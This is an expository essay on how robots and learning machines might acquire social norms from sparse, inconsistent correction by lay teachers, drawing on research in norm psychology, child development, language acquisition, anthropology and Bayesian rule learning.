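# How machines could learn norms from everyday correction by untrained teachers

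## What norms are, and the ways people teach them

A norm is a standard, shared by a community, of what one ought or ought not to do in a given kind of situation, such as queuing in a shop or keeping quiet in a library. Hardly anyone learns norms from a lesson. Malle, Bello and Scheutz noted in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019) that signs stating a norm are rare, and that spoken statements of norms may be rarer still. People learn norms by watching others and from situated correction, which signals that an action was wrong, or how to do it right, given where and when it happens. For example, someone at the next desk in a library might hiss at a person who is talking, or a host might move a guest's glass onto a coaster. Most people who give such corrections are lay teachers, with no training in robotics, machine learning or pedagogy, and they are not consistent.

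This interests engineers because robots and other learning machines are moving into places full of norms that no designer could list beforehand. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues write in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* that ordinary users cannot yet teach any robot the way they would train pets, children or junior colleagues. How much of the human process a machine could adopt depends partly on what a norm is and partly on how much information a correction carries.

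### Norms, habits and preferences

Developmental psychologists need a precise definition of norms because they have to decide when a small child has grasped a norm and when the child is merely doing what is usual. In *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023) give norms four features. First, a norm sets a standard of correctness for judging actions right or wrong. Second, it has normative force, meaning that it gives people a reason to act and a reason to object when others don't comply. Unlike gravity, a norm makes sense only where people can break it. Third, it is general, so the rule about queuing applies to any customer in any grocery store. Fourth, it depends on context, so playing the ball with the hand is correct in handball but a foul in soccer.

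A norm can be both general and dependent on context because it has a scope, meaning the actions, places and people to which it applies. It holds for everyone within that scope but may not hold outside it. Schmidt and Rakoczy conclude that children have a working grasp of all four features by the age of two or three.

A habit lacks the force of a norm. In "It is the norm to go to the bakery on Saturday mornings," the word "norm" only describes what people usually do. If the bakery is empty one Saturday, people who expected a crowd revise their prediction. But if somebody jumps the queue, the other customers still expect people to wait their turn, and they tell the person to go to the back.

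Even very common preferences differ from norms in a similar way. Malle, Bello and Scheutz define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and demand that others in the community follow it too. Many people put milk in their coffee, but this is only a preference because they do not demand it of one another, as they do with lining up to order, which is a norm. People often respond to violations with sanctions, which penalize the violation or mark it as wrong, and range from a frown to exclusion. The definition leaves sanctions out, which is reasonable because a community might follow a norm so well that nobody ever needed them.

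These distinctions are hard to draw for a learner who can only watch. Malle, Bello and Scheutz give the example of an ice-cream stand in summer. Half the people on the beach may be queuing at it and the other half eating ice cream, yet only the queuing follows a norm. Two clues they offer are that people queue in much the same way but eat in many ways, and that people queue even though they would rather not wait. Prohibitions provide few such clues, because a person who obeys one usually does nothing visible. A robot might watch a family for a month, never see a wet cup on the dining table, and not know whether this was due to a rule or chance. It would learn far more from hearing one sharp remark to somebody who put a wet cup there.

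### Four ways of teaching

Suppose a household robot rinses a cup and puts it, still wet, on a wooden table in the living room, and someone there objects.

That person can demonstrate the task by picking up the cup and carrying it to the draining board while the robot watches, so that the robot can copy the action. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) formally describes a demonstration as a sequence of pairs, each consisting of a situation and the action taken there. A demonstration gives the robot one complete, acceptable way of doing the job, but it doesn't show which parts matter. The route across the kitchen, the hand that held the cup and the draining board may all be incidental. A demonstration also covers only the situations the teacher happens to encounter, and the teacher has to be able to do the task.

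The person can also say "put it on the draining board", or "wet things never go on wood". Both are instruction, which means telling the learner what to do or what the rule is, but the first covers only the object at hand, while the second covers anything wet. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, put the two in separate categories, one for feedback that communicates a desired behaviour and one for descriptions, such as the remark that a certain type of wooden surface always needs a special cleaner. A stated rule comes closer than any other signal to giving the learner the norm itself. Even so, Malle, Bello and Scheutz hold that instruction always underspecifies both the action and the conditions for it. The rule about wet things, for example, doesn't specify whether a cold bottle with condensation on it counts as wet,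 or whether varnished wood counts as wood.

Evaluative feedback is praise, blame, reward or punishment, such as a frown, a "bad robot" or a thumbs-down in an app. It takes little effort to give, but it indicates only how good an action was, not what to do instead. It also concerns what the robot has already done, while instruction usually concerns the next step. A robot scolded after serving a cup of water can tell that something was wrong, but the problem might be the choice of table, the water, the noise of the cup landing, or the interruption of a conversation. Baraka and colleagues add that a robot may get conflicting feedback on similar actions from different people, or from one person whose attention wanders. Metz and colleagues point out that a learner can interpret silence as agreement, but the person may have left the room.

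Finally, the person can take hold of the robot's arm and steer it away from the table. Metz and colleagues class this physical correction as relative feedback, since it compares the robot's attempt with something better. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which treats every kind of teaching as a choice among options, models the push as one that probably led to a path the person liked more than the other possible pushes would have. A push is quick and identifies the moment at issue precisely. But the robot can't tell from it how far to continue in the new direction, because the person may have let go as soon as the cup cleared the table. Nor can it tell why the person pushed, since a push away from bare wood and a push away from a sleeping cat can produce identical readings in the arm's sensors.

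Engineers usually give teachers a fixed set of buttons, but there is decent evidence that people use roughly these signals unprompted. For *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 lay people videos of two simulated robots in training, one cleaning a room and the other pushing a box of medication across a table, and asked them to describe in a blank text box how they would help. The 204 answers contained evaluative feedback, corrective advice, demonstration, information sharing, and deliberate withholding, where the teacher chooses to stand back. Because participants could only type, the study counts a path described in words as a demonstration, and no one could teach by physically moving a robot's arm.

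Baraka and colleagues also list ranking, in which a teacher orders several attempts by quality. Developers use the simplest form of ranking to train language models when they collect preference labels, in which a rater judges which of two outputs is better.

### Policies and rewards

Many of the algorithms that turn such signals into behaviour belong to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. At each step the learner takes an action in its current situation and arrives in a new one. A reward function gives situations or actions a numerical score, and the learner searches for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that earns as much reward as possible over time. If a robot gets a large score for reaching the kitchen and loses a little for every second on the way, with enough practice it will find the quickest route,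 even across a freshly mopped floor if the reward function has no penalty for that. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, call such a robot "the ultimate rationally selfish agent". Designers can add a penalty for crossing the wet floor if they think of it. But Metz and colleagues remark that in many real problems, writing down a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem. The learner then has to estimate the function from what people say and do.

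A robot learning a reward function learns a penalty for cups on the table whether one resident dislikes them there or the whole household forbids them. Malle, Rosen and colleagues object that, without further differentiation, a reward function does not separate personal preferences from the norms of a community. The difference hardly matters while the same resident is giving the orders, but it starts to matter when that resident moves out, or when a guest puts a cup down and the robot has to judge whether the guest has made a mistake.

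They also argue that norms give actions value beyond their results. A nurse's robot may deliver information politely or bluntly, and the outcome "information delivered" is the same. One could object that the patient is happier in the polite case and that the reward function should include this. They reply that the robot would then need a reward function tuned to other people's states of mind, whereas a robot that follows the norm of politeness would not. This looks like a point more about practicality than principle. A reward function can cover a great deal if the description of each situation is rich enough, but a person or a learning process has to supply that detail.

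### "Not there"

Suppose the person at the wooden table says only "not there". *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) defines instruction as communicating an action for a given state, and evaluative feedback as communicating whether a performed action was correct. It sets aside a mixed kind, instruction about past actions, and "not there" belongs with that kind. The person rejects what the robot did and rules out one place, without naming a better one. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* describes a literal interpretation of language, in which an utterance stands for all the behaviours that fit it, all equally likely. "Not there" would then cover every behaviour that leaves the cup somewhere else, including on the floor.

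At least four rules fit the remark, and they disagree as soon as the robot meets a new case:

| Possible rule | Dry cup, same table, guests gone | Wet vase on a wooden shelf | Wet cup on a glass table | Book on the same table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cups on tables | wrong | fine | wrong | fine |
| Nothing wet on wood | fine | wrong | fine | fine |
| Nothing on this table | wrong | fine | fine | wrong |
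| No cups on this table while guests are here | fine | fine | fine | fine |

There are more. "There" might mean too close to the edge, or the speaker might be about to unfold a map.

Malle, Rosen and colleagues break a norm into five parts: the community that holds it, the context, the action, how strongly people demand or forbid the action, and how widely people comply. When someone says "Not there" to a robot putting down a wet cup, the robot learns only that something about the action is forbidden. It doesn't learn who holds the norm, when it applies, how strong it is or how widely people follow it. It also doesn't learn where to put the cup instead, which is a general weakness of prohibitions as guides to behaviour.

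Whether a norm is a prescription or a prohibition may help a robot guess the contexts in which it applies. In one study, 80 people looked at pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and typed what people are supposed to do there or are not allowed to do. Among the ten most common answers of each kind for each of eight scenes, 70 of 80 prescriptions belonged to a single scene, compared with 37 of 80 prohibitions, so prohibitions seem to apply in more settings. These figures are of little help with norms about furniture, however. Scenes as different as a boardroom and a cave have few norms in common to begin with, while two rooms of one house probably share many, and the study has no evidence on whether a rule for tables extends to shelves.

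### What a norm-competent machine would need

Malle, Bello and Scheutz derive their requirements for the machine from the properties of human norms. The machine must tell prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions apart because each affects planning differently. A prescription creates a goal, a prohibition stops the pursuit of one, and a permission allows a current goal to remain. The machine must also recognise the context from the room, the time, the event, the people present and its own role, and then retrieve the norms that apply. In 2019 they judged that machines could not recognise the relations that define a context. Models that interpret images and text together have since made that judgement out of date.

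The machine would also keep two estimates for each norm, one of its prevalence (the share of people who comply) and one of how strongly people demand it. In English, the strength of a prohibition ranges from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and a learner can partly infer the strength of a demand from how loudly people object. Demand can stay strong while prevalence falls, as when a custom is dying but people still insist on it. Strength of demand matters most when norms conflict. If a guest with a bad back asks for the cup to be put within reach and the wooden table is the only surface nearby, the robot has to break some norm, and it should break the weaker one. Malle, Bello and Scheutz also want the norms stored in some structure, probably a network with strong or widely held norms at the core, though they admit that little is known about how people organise theirs.

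The paper names four kinds of evidence from which a machine could learn norms: explicit instruction, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour for the person who acts and for others, and approval or disapproval. Each is incomplete. Nobody gets praise for standing in line, so approval teaches little about ordinary prescriptions. Disapproval teaches a prohibition only after somebody has broken it, and it is scarcest in well-behaved communities, where one would want a robot to learn. Nor would anyone want a robot to find out by trial and error what a family will not tolerate. The paper therefore proposes a hybrid. Designers build in a starting set of legal, moral and social norms, and the machine adds to it and revises it through instruction, observation and feedback, asking for advice when necessary. This is a specification drawn from psychology, and the paper reports no machine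 that meets it. The learning half comes close to what may be called normative competence, the ability to work out from interaction which norms a community enforces and to adjust to them.

When a teacher says "Not there" to the robot with the wet cup, the teacher may be judging its last action or telling it to pick the cup up again. Malle, Rosen and colleagues distinguish three mistakes that a teacher may be correcting: the robot has misjudged the context, it lacks a norm, or it knows the norm but gives it the wrong weight. A robot that knew a wet cup could stain wood, but put it down anyway to free its hands, needs a different correction from one that didn't know about water stains.

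The robot has to guess how far the remark extends, since the speaker has probably not thought about vases or glass. The table above shows how much depends on that guess. If the robot guesses narrowly, the family will have to repeat the correction for every object and surface. A wide guess may lead it to stop putting cups on any table, and nobody may notice the error for weeks because they see no wrong action to correct.

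The speaker may also be wrong. A visitor can mistake laminate for oak, one resident can present a personal preference as a house rule, and another can want the opposite. Teacher noise is the difference between the feedback a teacher gives and the feedback the norm calls for, including feedback the teacher fails to give. Malle, Bello and Scheutz trust communities to make up for the failings of some teachers, as they do with children. That may work over months and with many teachers, but a robot that has heard one remark from one person must decide sooner whether it has learned a house rule or one person's wish.

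## What correction young children receive at home

Toddlers seldom have to learn from a single remark, whereas a robot that hears "not there" only once has to guess what the speaker meant. Dahl (2016), in *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, found that American mothers stepped in to stop or criticise something their child was doing 10.3 times an hour, or about once every six minutes.

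An observer visited 26 families in the western United States when the child was 14 months old, 24 of them again at 19 months, and 22 at 24 months. Each visit lasted two and a half hours and included a mealtime, with the mother and an older sibling present. The observer asked the mother to carry on as usual, filmed from a distance and logged every intervention. Research assistants who did not know the hypotheses then coded the recordings. The reason was unclear for typically 30 to 40% of interventions, for example when a mother kept the child out of a cabinet and the observer didn't know what was in it, so the observer phoned the mother afterwards to ask. A one-year-old is presumably unsure of the reason more often than a trained adult with a video recording.

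Dahl sorted the 1,861 interventions from the 72 visits by what the child had done. In 120, the child had used force against a parent, a sibling or a pet. In 699, the child was doing something dangerous to itself, such as climbing on furniture. In the other 1,042, the child was doing something merely inconvenient, such as spilling food or playing with a breakable object.

Mothers gave a reason in 41% of situations. When they explained why hurting someone was wrong, they mentioned harm to others 63% of the time. For inconveniences, the most common reasons fitted no category. For example, a mother might tell a child not to get the toys out now because the family is about to leave for Grandpa's house, a correction that applies for perhaps ten minutes. Mothers rarely stated a general rule, such as "We don't run in the stairs". They did so in 11 to 17% of the situations in which they explained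 anything, or roughly one intervention in twenty, which is one stated rule every two hours.

### Firm about hitting, flexible about mess

Mothers did not treat all offences alike:

| | Harm to others | Danger to the child | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother first stepped in after the child had completed the act | 33% | 7% | 10% |
| Direct commands ("Put the phone down"), as a share of all commands | 90% | 76% | 73% |
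| Mother distracted the child | 4.2% | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| Mother comforted or soothed a child who was upset | 8% | 41% | 51% |
| Mother compromised or relented | 2.5% | 7.0% | 10.3% |
| Child obeyed the first intervention | 59% | 42% | 46% |
| Child protested aloud | 3.3% | 5.2% | 7.2% |

Mothers were firmer about harm to others than about danger to the child, even though coders rated the possible injury lower for harm to others (an average of 2.05 on a five-point scale, against 2.94). Dahl suggests three reasons for the firmness about hitting. Mothers rated it as the most important thing to forbid, and it is hard to prevent, because no barrier works against it the way a gate works on a staircase. A child who falls off the couch also learns something from the fall, while a child who hits a sibling feels no pain and has to learn from other people's reactions.

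A mother may forbid climbing on the couch, then relent when the child keeps at it and hold the child's hand while it climbs. A learner that took each signal at face value would conclude that climbing was wrong at first and fine a minute later. Dahl suggests that children may instead learn that they can negotiate rules about mess but not rules about hitting. If so, some of the apparent inconsistency in correction is evidence of how strongly people demand that others follow a norm, which is one of the quantities Malle and colleagues want a machine to estimate.

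The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The figure for how often mothers relented over harm to others rests on about three cases out of 120, and it does not differ significantly from the figure for danger. The children's behaviour fits the idea, since they obeyed most readily where their mothers were firmest. The pattern held when Dahl left out situations with physical intervention, so mothers holding the children back doesn't fully explain it. But obeying may also be easier after hurting someone, because a slap is over in a second and a child who then wanders off counts as having obeyed, whereas a child halfway up a bookcase has to stop climbing.

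### Violations that passed without comment

The observers logged only interventions. If a child pulled books off a shelf six times and the mother objected twice, the log would contain only those two objections. Some violations surely went uncorrected, because one mother told the researchers that she picked her battles. The study therefore can't show how likely a violation is to draw a correction, which a learner would need to know before treating silence as permission. It also doesn't cover corrections from fathers or siblings.

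Conventional violations, meaning breaches of customs such as table manners, made up about 2% of all situations, or some 40 events in 180 hours, and Dahl left them out of the analysis. Much of what a child or robot new to a household has to learn is arbitrary local customs like these. Parents may well turn to them later, when the child can talk and no longer bites people, but the study ended at 24 months, too early to show whether they do.

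### Errors of grammar

A transcript of a child's speech contains every error, including those the parents ignored, so researchers on language learning can calculate what share of errors parents correct. Dahl lacked the total needed for such a calculation. Parents are untrained teachers of grammar as well as conduct, and psychologists have argued for half a century over whether they correct children's grammar at all.

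Brown and Hanlon reported in 1970 that parents' explicit approval or disapproval depended on the meaning of a child's utterance, not on whether it was well formed. A child who points at two mice and says "two mouses" will probably hear "yes", while one who calls two hamsters "two mice" will hear "no". *Brown & Hanlon revisited* (Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman, 1984) found the same for explicit approval among 40 mothers and their children. The finding matters because a child who is never told which sentences are wrong must have some internal way to get rid of errors.

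Explicit approval is a narrow measure. Demetras, Post and Snow (1986), in *Feedback to first language learners*, also looked at repetitions and clarification questions, such as a puzzled "what?". Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, concentrated on reformulations, in which the adult restates what the child meant in the correct form, as in "Yes, those are mice!" They followed five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two learning French. The adults reformulated utterances with errors significantly more often than they repeated error-free ones, and did so at similar rates for errors of sound, word form, vocabulary and syntax. The children appeared to notice the reformulations, since they repeated the corrected element, acknowledged it with a "yeah", or rejected the new version when the adult had misunderstood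 them.

Estimates of how often parents reformulate children's errors have ranged from 15% to 48%. In *Of Mouses and Mans*, Waller, Yurovsky and Nozari (2024) searched a large archive of recorded conversations for irregular plurals spoken by 227 children. Children aged four and under made 197 errors while talking to parents or grandparents. The adults reformulated 25% of the errors, repeated 16% with the mistake, and moved on from the rest. Children tried the word again after only seven of the 50 reformulations. They made the same mistake five times and corrected it twice, so an immediate correction followed 4% of reformulations.

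Waller and colleagues also used entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to calculate how much an adult's reply reveals about whether the child was right. If a share *p* of utterances is wrong, the entropy in bits is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It is 1 when right and wrong are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. With 8.1% of plurals wrong, the entropy was 0.407 bits, and knowing whether the adult had reformulated the child's utterance reduced it to 0.335.

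Despite that modest average, a reformulation was strong evidence of an error. Adults changed a correct plural in only 3 of 2,221 cases, so 50 of the 53 reformulations followed a real error, and a child who hears one can be about 94% sure of having made a mistake. When the adult did not reformulate, the chance of an error was still 6.2%, barely below the overall rate of 8.1%, so the child could learn almost nothing from the lack of a reformulation.

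Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, argued that feedback of this kind is too weak to matter. By his calculation, a child could be fairly sure that a sentence was ungrammatical only after saying that exact sentence at least 85 times, and few children repeat a sentence even ten times. An invented example shows why the number is so large. Suppose a parent says "what?" after 30% of ungrammatical sentences and 20% of grammatical ones. A child who says one sentence ten times can expect three such replies if it is ungrammatical and two if it is grammatical, and chance easily produces a difference of one.

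But Marcus's estimate depends on how often the signal follows correct sentences, so it doesn't apply to every kind of feedback. For irregular plurals that rate was close to zero, and at a reformulation rate of 25% a child would need about four attempts on average to get a reformulation. Two of his other objections are stronger. No kind of feedback reaches all children at all ages for all types of error, and some of the apparent feedback may result only from how researchers define replies. Parents nearly always speak grammatically, so their plural will differ from the child's mainly when the child has made a mistake, even if they don't intend to correct anyone. A reformulation may then teach the child no more than any other sentence with "mice" in it.

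Waller and colleagues tested roughly this in two experiments, with 56 and 99 children aged three and four. In a game about a broken dream machine, children either tried a plural first and then heard the experimenter's correct version, or heard the correct version before they spoke. Each child in the first experiment was given only one of these arrangements, and each child in the second was given both. If correction teaches children more than hearing the correct form beforehand, the first arrangement should work better. It did not always work, and when it did, it was no better than the second. An earlier experiment by Saxton had favoured correction, but there the children were openly learning made-up verbs, such as "pell" with the past tense "pold". Perhaps correction helps most when children know they are being taught, which is seldom the case at home.

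Correction may matter more for learning prohibitions than for learning plurals. A child hears correct plurals all day and can learn from them without being corrected. Ramscar (2013) argues that children can even learn from the absence of forms they expected to hear. Prohibitions are harder to pick up from other people's good behaviour. Adults also correct behaviour more bluntly than they correct plurals. Only two of the adults' replies to plurals were of the kind "you mean mice", whereas most of the commands mothers gave toddlers in Dahl's study were direct.

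### Where adults explain little

The figure of ten maternal interventions an hour comes from educated Californians and similar families, and other parents treat young children differently. Dahl cites the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who noted that the Inuit families she observed rarely corrected very young children explicitly. Among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in lowland Bolivia, children under four are spoken to for less than a minute per daylight hour, according to *The cultural evolution of teaching* (2023), which leaves little time for explanations.

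Anthropologists disagree about whether adults in small-scale societies teach at all, largely because they define teaching differently. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* (2017), a review of studies of forager children, finds that teaching plays a part if it includes demonstration, commands and feedback. Commands were the most common form among both the Aka, Central African foragers, and their farming neighbours, the Ngandu. Observers may also miss teaching because it is brief. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* (2016) closely analysed video of Aka parents and found far more teaching than expected, in episodes that often lasted less than three or four seconds. The recordings come from leisure time in camp, which may have raised the count. Still, an anthropologist noting down everything a child does each minute could easily overlook a frown or a "no" that takes less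 than three seconds.

In the most recent fieldwork, *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge*, Bira, Hewlett and Hagen (2026) followed 59 children aged 3 to 18 in southern Ethiopia for two hours each. About half were Koygu, who traditionally live by hunting and gathering, and the others were Nyangatom, who herd livestock. The researchers recorded 341 learning events and sorted what the children learned into transparent skills such as fetching water, complex skills such as making boats, and opaque knowledge. Opaque knowledge, where one can't see how an action serves its purpose, includes social norms, marriage rules and kin terms. Learning that involved teaching was 15 percentage points more likely to concern opaque knowledge than learning without it. Nyangatom children, for example, learn gestures of respect through explicit instruction, and adults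 give immediate feedback when a child gets one wrong.

This result is partly circular, because one test of whether a skill was transparent was whether children could learn it without instruction. But complex skills failed that test too, and they were less common in teaching than in other kinds of learning, so circularity can't fully explain the result. *Development of social learning and play in BaYaka hunter-gatherers of Congo* (2019) describes a similar division, in which children are taught abstract information but learn visible skills by observation. Even parents who let children work out for themselves how to use a digging stick seem to step in on matters of conduct.

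Who steps in also varies. Children in Nyangatom society, which ranks people by generation, learned more from parents and other adults, while children of the more egalitarian Koygu learned more from other children. *Where innovations flourish* (2020) cites observations of Hadza and BaYaka foragers in which children received about 75% of their teaching in subsistence skills from other children, although adults were within sight or hearing more than half the time. If the same is true of norms, many of the untrained teachers are children who have only just learned the norms themselves.

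Ngandu farm children received three times as much instruction as Aka children, according to earlier work that Bira and colleagues cite. Children in both groups become competent members of their communities, so frequent explicit correction can't be a general requirement. The minimum amount needed is unknown, because these studies counted teaching without testing how well each child knew the norms.

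### Inconsistent discipline

Some parents are much less consistent than others. They threaten a punishment and then drop it, or enforce a rule only on some days. Their children tend to be more aggressive, perhaps because a child who gets mixed signals fails to learn the rule. Aggressive children may also wear their parents down, and parents may pass on genes that make them inconsistent and their children aggressive.

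Bright, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Triangulating evidence for genetic and environmental components of associations between parental behaviours*, tried to separate the mother's effect on the child, the child's effect on the mother, and the genes they share. They first used questionnaires from 42,538 Norwegian mothers, some of them twins or sisters, about 53,532 children aged about five. A child shares as many genes with its mother's identical twin as with its mother, but doesn't grow up with the twin. If the aunt's discipline is linked to the child's aggression about as strongly as the mother's is, genes are the more likely cause. Inconsistent discipline and aggression had a modest correlation of 0.22, and shared genes accounted for 47% of it. The model that best fitted the remainder included an effect of the child on the mother but none of the mother on the child.

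The second sample consisted of 561 American children adopted soon after birth by parents who shared no genes with them. Between the ages of four and a half and eight, a child's aggression again predicted the mother's inconsistency, but her inconsistency did not significantly predict the child's aggression. The estimate of that second effect within a single time point was very imprecise, so inconsistency may still do harm. When fathers reported on both themselves and the child, the two influenced each other. When one parent described the discipline and the other described the child, neither effect was significant, which suggests that part of the link comes from how a single parent fills in a questionnaire. The families in both samples were also better off than average. Aggression is a poor test of whether a child has learned a norm, since a child may know that hitting is wrong and hit anyway.

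Studies of harsh parenting, as distinct from inconsistent parenting, also find that parents and children influence each other. In a Brazilian birth cohort, *Harsh parenting and child conduct and emotional problems* reports effects of similar size in each direction between the ages of 6 and 11. *Reciprocal Pathways Linking Harsh Parenting and Conduct Problems in Early Childhood* (2026) traced both effects through the child's difficulty in controlling emotions, and found that the path from child to parent was about four times as large as the reverse.

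The psychologist Gerald Patterson's coercion model describes how such a loop could work. As *Bidirectional Effects between Parenting and Aggressive Child Behavior* (2016) summarises it, a child's aggression provokes negative discipline, and the child resists by behaving worse. Bright and colleagues add that the parent then backs down. Their own results support only half of the loop, since they found no significant path from mothers' inconsistency to later aggression.

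In the homes Dahl observed, mothers were more likely to soothe a toddler or offer a compromise when the child got upset over a forbidden object or a dangerous climb, but the child's distress made no difference after it had hit somebody. The learner's reaction therefore changes the feedback, so the teacher's errors are not random. A robot that never protests would presumably get fewer concessions, while one designed to look upset when scolded might get more.

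## How children infer a rule from few and inconsistent signals

A toddler at home hears a stated rule about once every two hours, and a mother who has objected to something may give in when the child protests. Children still infer rules from such sparse and inconsistent evidence, and by age three they enforce some of them on other people. Psychologists disagree about how much of a rule children learn from the evidence and how much they supply themselves.

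### A norm from a single action

Three-year-olds sometimes infer a norm without being corrected. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), Schmidt, Butler, Heinz and Tomasello tested whether children would do this when an adult had done nothing to suggest a norm. As Schmidt and Rakoczy describe the set-up, a child happened to see a stranger take some junk out of a rubbish bag and do something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell forward a little with a piece of wood. The stranger did not address the child or say how the action ought to be done. The children imitated the action, and many of them protested when a third party handled the same objects differently.

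In a comparison condition, the adult marked the action as an accident, and the children then inferred no norm. They had still seen a shell move across a surface, so recently seeing the event can't by itself explain the protests. The adult's apparent intention made the difference. In an earlier experiment by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), young three-year-olds likewise inferred a norm when an adult performed a new action as if it were a familiar routine, but not when the adult seemed to be making it up on the spot.

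Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) showed three-year-olds how to use an unfamiliar object, either in a lesson or by using it without addressing them, and then had a series of newcomers use it differently. Children protested in both cases, but those who had been given a lesson kept protesting for longer as successive newcomers ignored them.

The children in the 2016 experiment inferred a norm about snail shells where none existed. Schmidt and Rakoczy call this tendency "promiscuous normativity" and suggest that it helps children pick up a huge number of customs quickly. This is plausible because a child who wrongly believes in a rule about shells loses almost nothing, and an adult who hears the protest can say that either way is fine, whereas a child who misses a real rule keeps breaking it. The guess is also probably right more often outside the laboratory, since most of what adults do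 deliberately with cups, doors and cutlery follows some convention.

Children also often treat what a group usually does as what its members should do. In experiments with two invented peoples, the Hibbles and the Glerks, researchers told children that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones. Most children between 3 and 12 then said that it was not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries, and the youngest were especially likely to say so. Adults show a similar tendency. In a survey in 30 European countries, cited in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023), people rated questionable behaviours, such as paying cash to avoid tax, as more justifiable the more common they thought they were.

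A robot that tended to infer a rule from a single action, as small children do, would be a nuisance. It might see one resident drop the house keys in the fruit bowl and then object when another hung them on a hook. People tolerate this in children because they are small and because adults correct them.

### The arithmetic of a suspicious coincidence

A child who guesses that a norm exists must also work out its scope, and adults rarely say what a rule does not cover. A parent who says "no shoes on the sofa" doesn't say which furniture shoes are allowed on.

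The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues explain how a learner could manage without such a list. In their rational-learning account, the learner gives each of several candidate rules a starting probability, called a prior. The learner then updates these probabilities by how well each rule predicts the violations that people point out, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

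Suppose a child has been scolded three times, each time for dropping something on the hall floor, and is trying to work out the rule. A narrow rule would forbid dropping things there, which covers four actions: dropping a coat, a bag, a hat or a shoe. A wide rule would forbid letting things lie there, which covers twelve actions: the same four, plus eight ways of walking past something another person has dropped.

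If violations occur at random among the actions a rule covers, the probability of *n* particular violations under a rule covering *s* actions is (1/*s*)ⁿ. Three particular violations have a probability of (1/4)³, or 1/64, under the narrow rule and (1/12)³, or 1/1,728, under the wide one, so they are 27 times as likely under the narrow rule. Under the wide rule, each scolding had only a one-in-three chance of being about dropping something, so three in a row would be a suspicious coincidence. A child who began by thinking the two rules equally likely should now be about 96% sure of the narrow one, even though nobody has said that walking past a coat is all right.

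This is called the size principle, and each further example multiplies its effect. One violation favours the narrow rule by 3 to 1, and five favour it by 243 to 1. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues used it in *Rational learners and moral rules* (2016) to explain why people tend to read a rule as forbidding an act, such as dropping litter, rather than an outcome, such as litter on the ground. If every example people hear is of someone doing something, the narrower rule, which forbids only the act, fits better.

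The calculation also shows that one correction can settle little. If the child had started out thinking the wide rule ten times as likely as the narrow one, the wide rule would still lead by more than 3 to 1 after one scolding, and after three the narrow rule would lead by only 2.7 to 1. Likewise, what the robot concludes from hearing "not there" once will depend mostly on what it assumed beforehand.

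The inference also depends heavily on the assumption that violations occur at random. In practice, a small child drops its own coat every day but seldom has a chance to ignore somebody else's. If nine out of ten of the child's violations would involve dropping its own coat even under the wide rule, three scoldings for dropping favour the narrow rule by only about 1.4 to 1. Parents also correct only what children happen to do when a parent is in the room. A learner who ignored this would wrongly conclude that many household rules apply only in the rooms where parents spend the most time, such as the kitchen.

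### Who the rule applies to

Some norms bind only certain people, such as visitors, cashiers or children. Psychologists have often proposed that children learn these limits through a built-in group bias. On this view, as soon as children think of people as a group, they treat the group's habits as binding only on its members. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether ordinary statistical inference could explain this learning instead.

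In one experiment, 480 adults saw an island with about 100 inhabitants, in most conditions a mixture of Hibbles and Glerks. Around 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then described four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, as breaking a rule. Participants judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too. The groups behaved alike throughout, and only their relative sizes changed. If the four offenders come from a group that makes up 20% of the island, the size principle favours a rule for that group alone by 5⁴, or 625, to 1. If the group makes up 80%, the principle favours that rule by only 2.4 to 1.

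A group bias would predict the same answers at every size, because it responds to the existence of a group and not to its share of the population. The adults' answers changed with the size of the group. But at every size they applied the rule to outsiders more often than the formula predicts for a learner who starts with no preference. Partington and colleagues ran the 20% and 80% versions with 120 children aged 5 to 8 as well:

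| Share of islanders in the offenders' group | Rule also applies to the other group: unbiased model | Adults | Children aged 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% (one group on the island) | 50% | 70% | not tested |

The children's results differed by age. When the offenders came from the small group, 38% of seven- and eight-year-olds extended the rule to the other group, which is not significantly more than the adults did, compared with 66% of five- and six-year-olds. Participants also judged a visitor called a Zorg, and the researchers counted how often a child confined the rule to the offenders' group on both questions. The older children did so in 17 of 51 usable trials when that group was small and in 8 of 45 when it was large. The younger children did so in 4 of 47 and 7 of 45, so they showed no sign of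 using group size in their judgements. They did show some sensitivity to group size when they stated the rule themselves, which suggests that they had noticed the proportions but did not rely on them when judging individuals.

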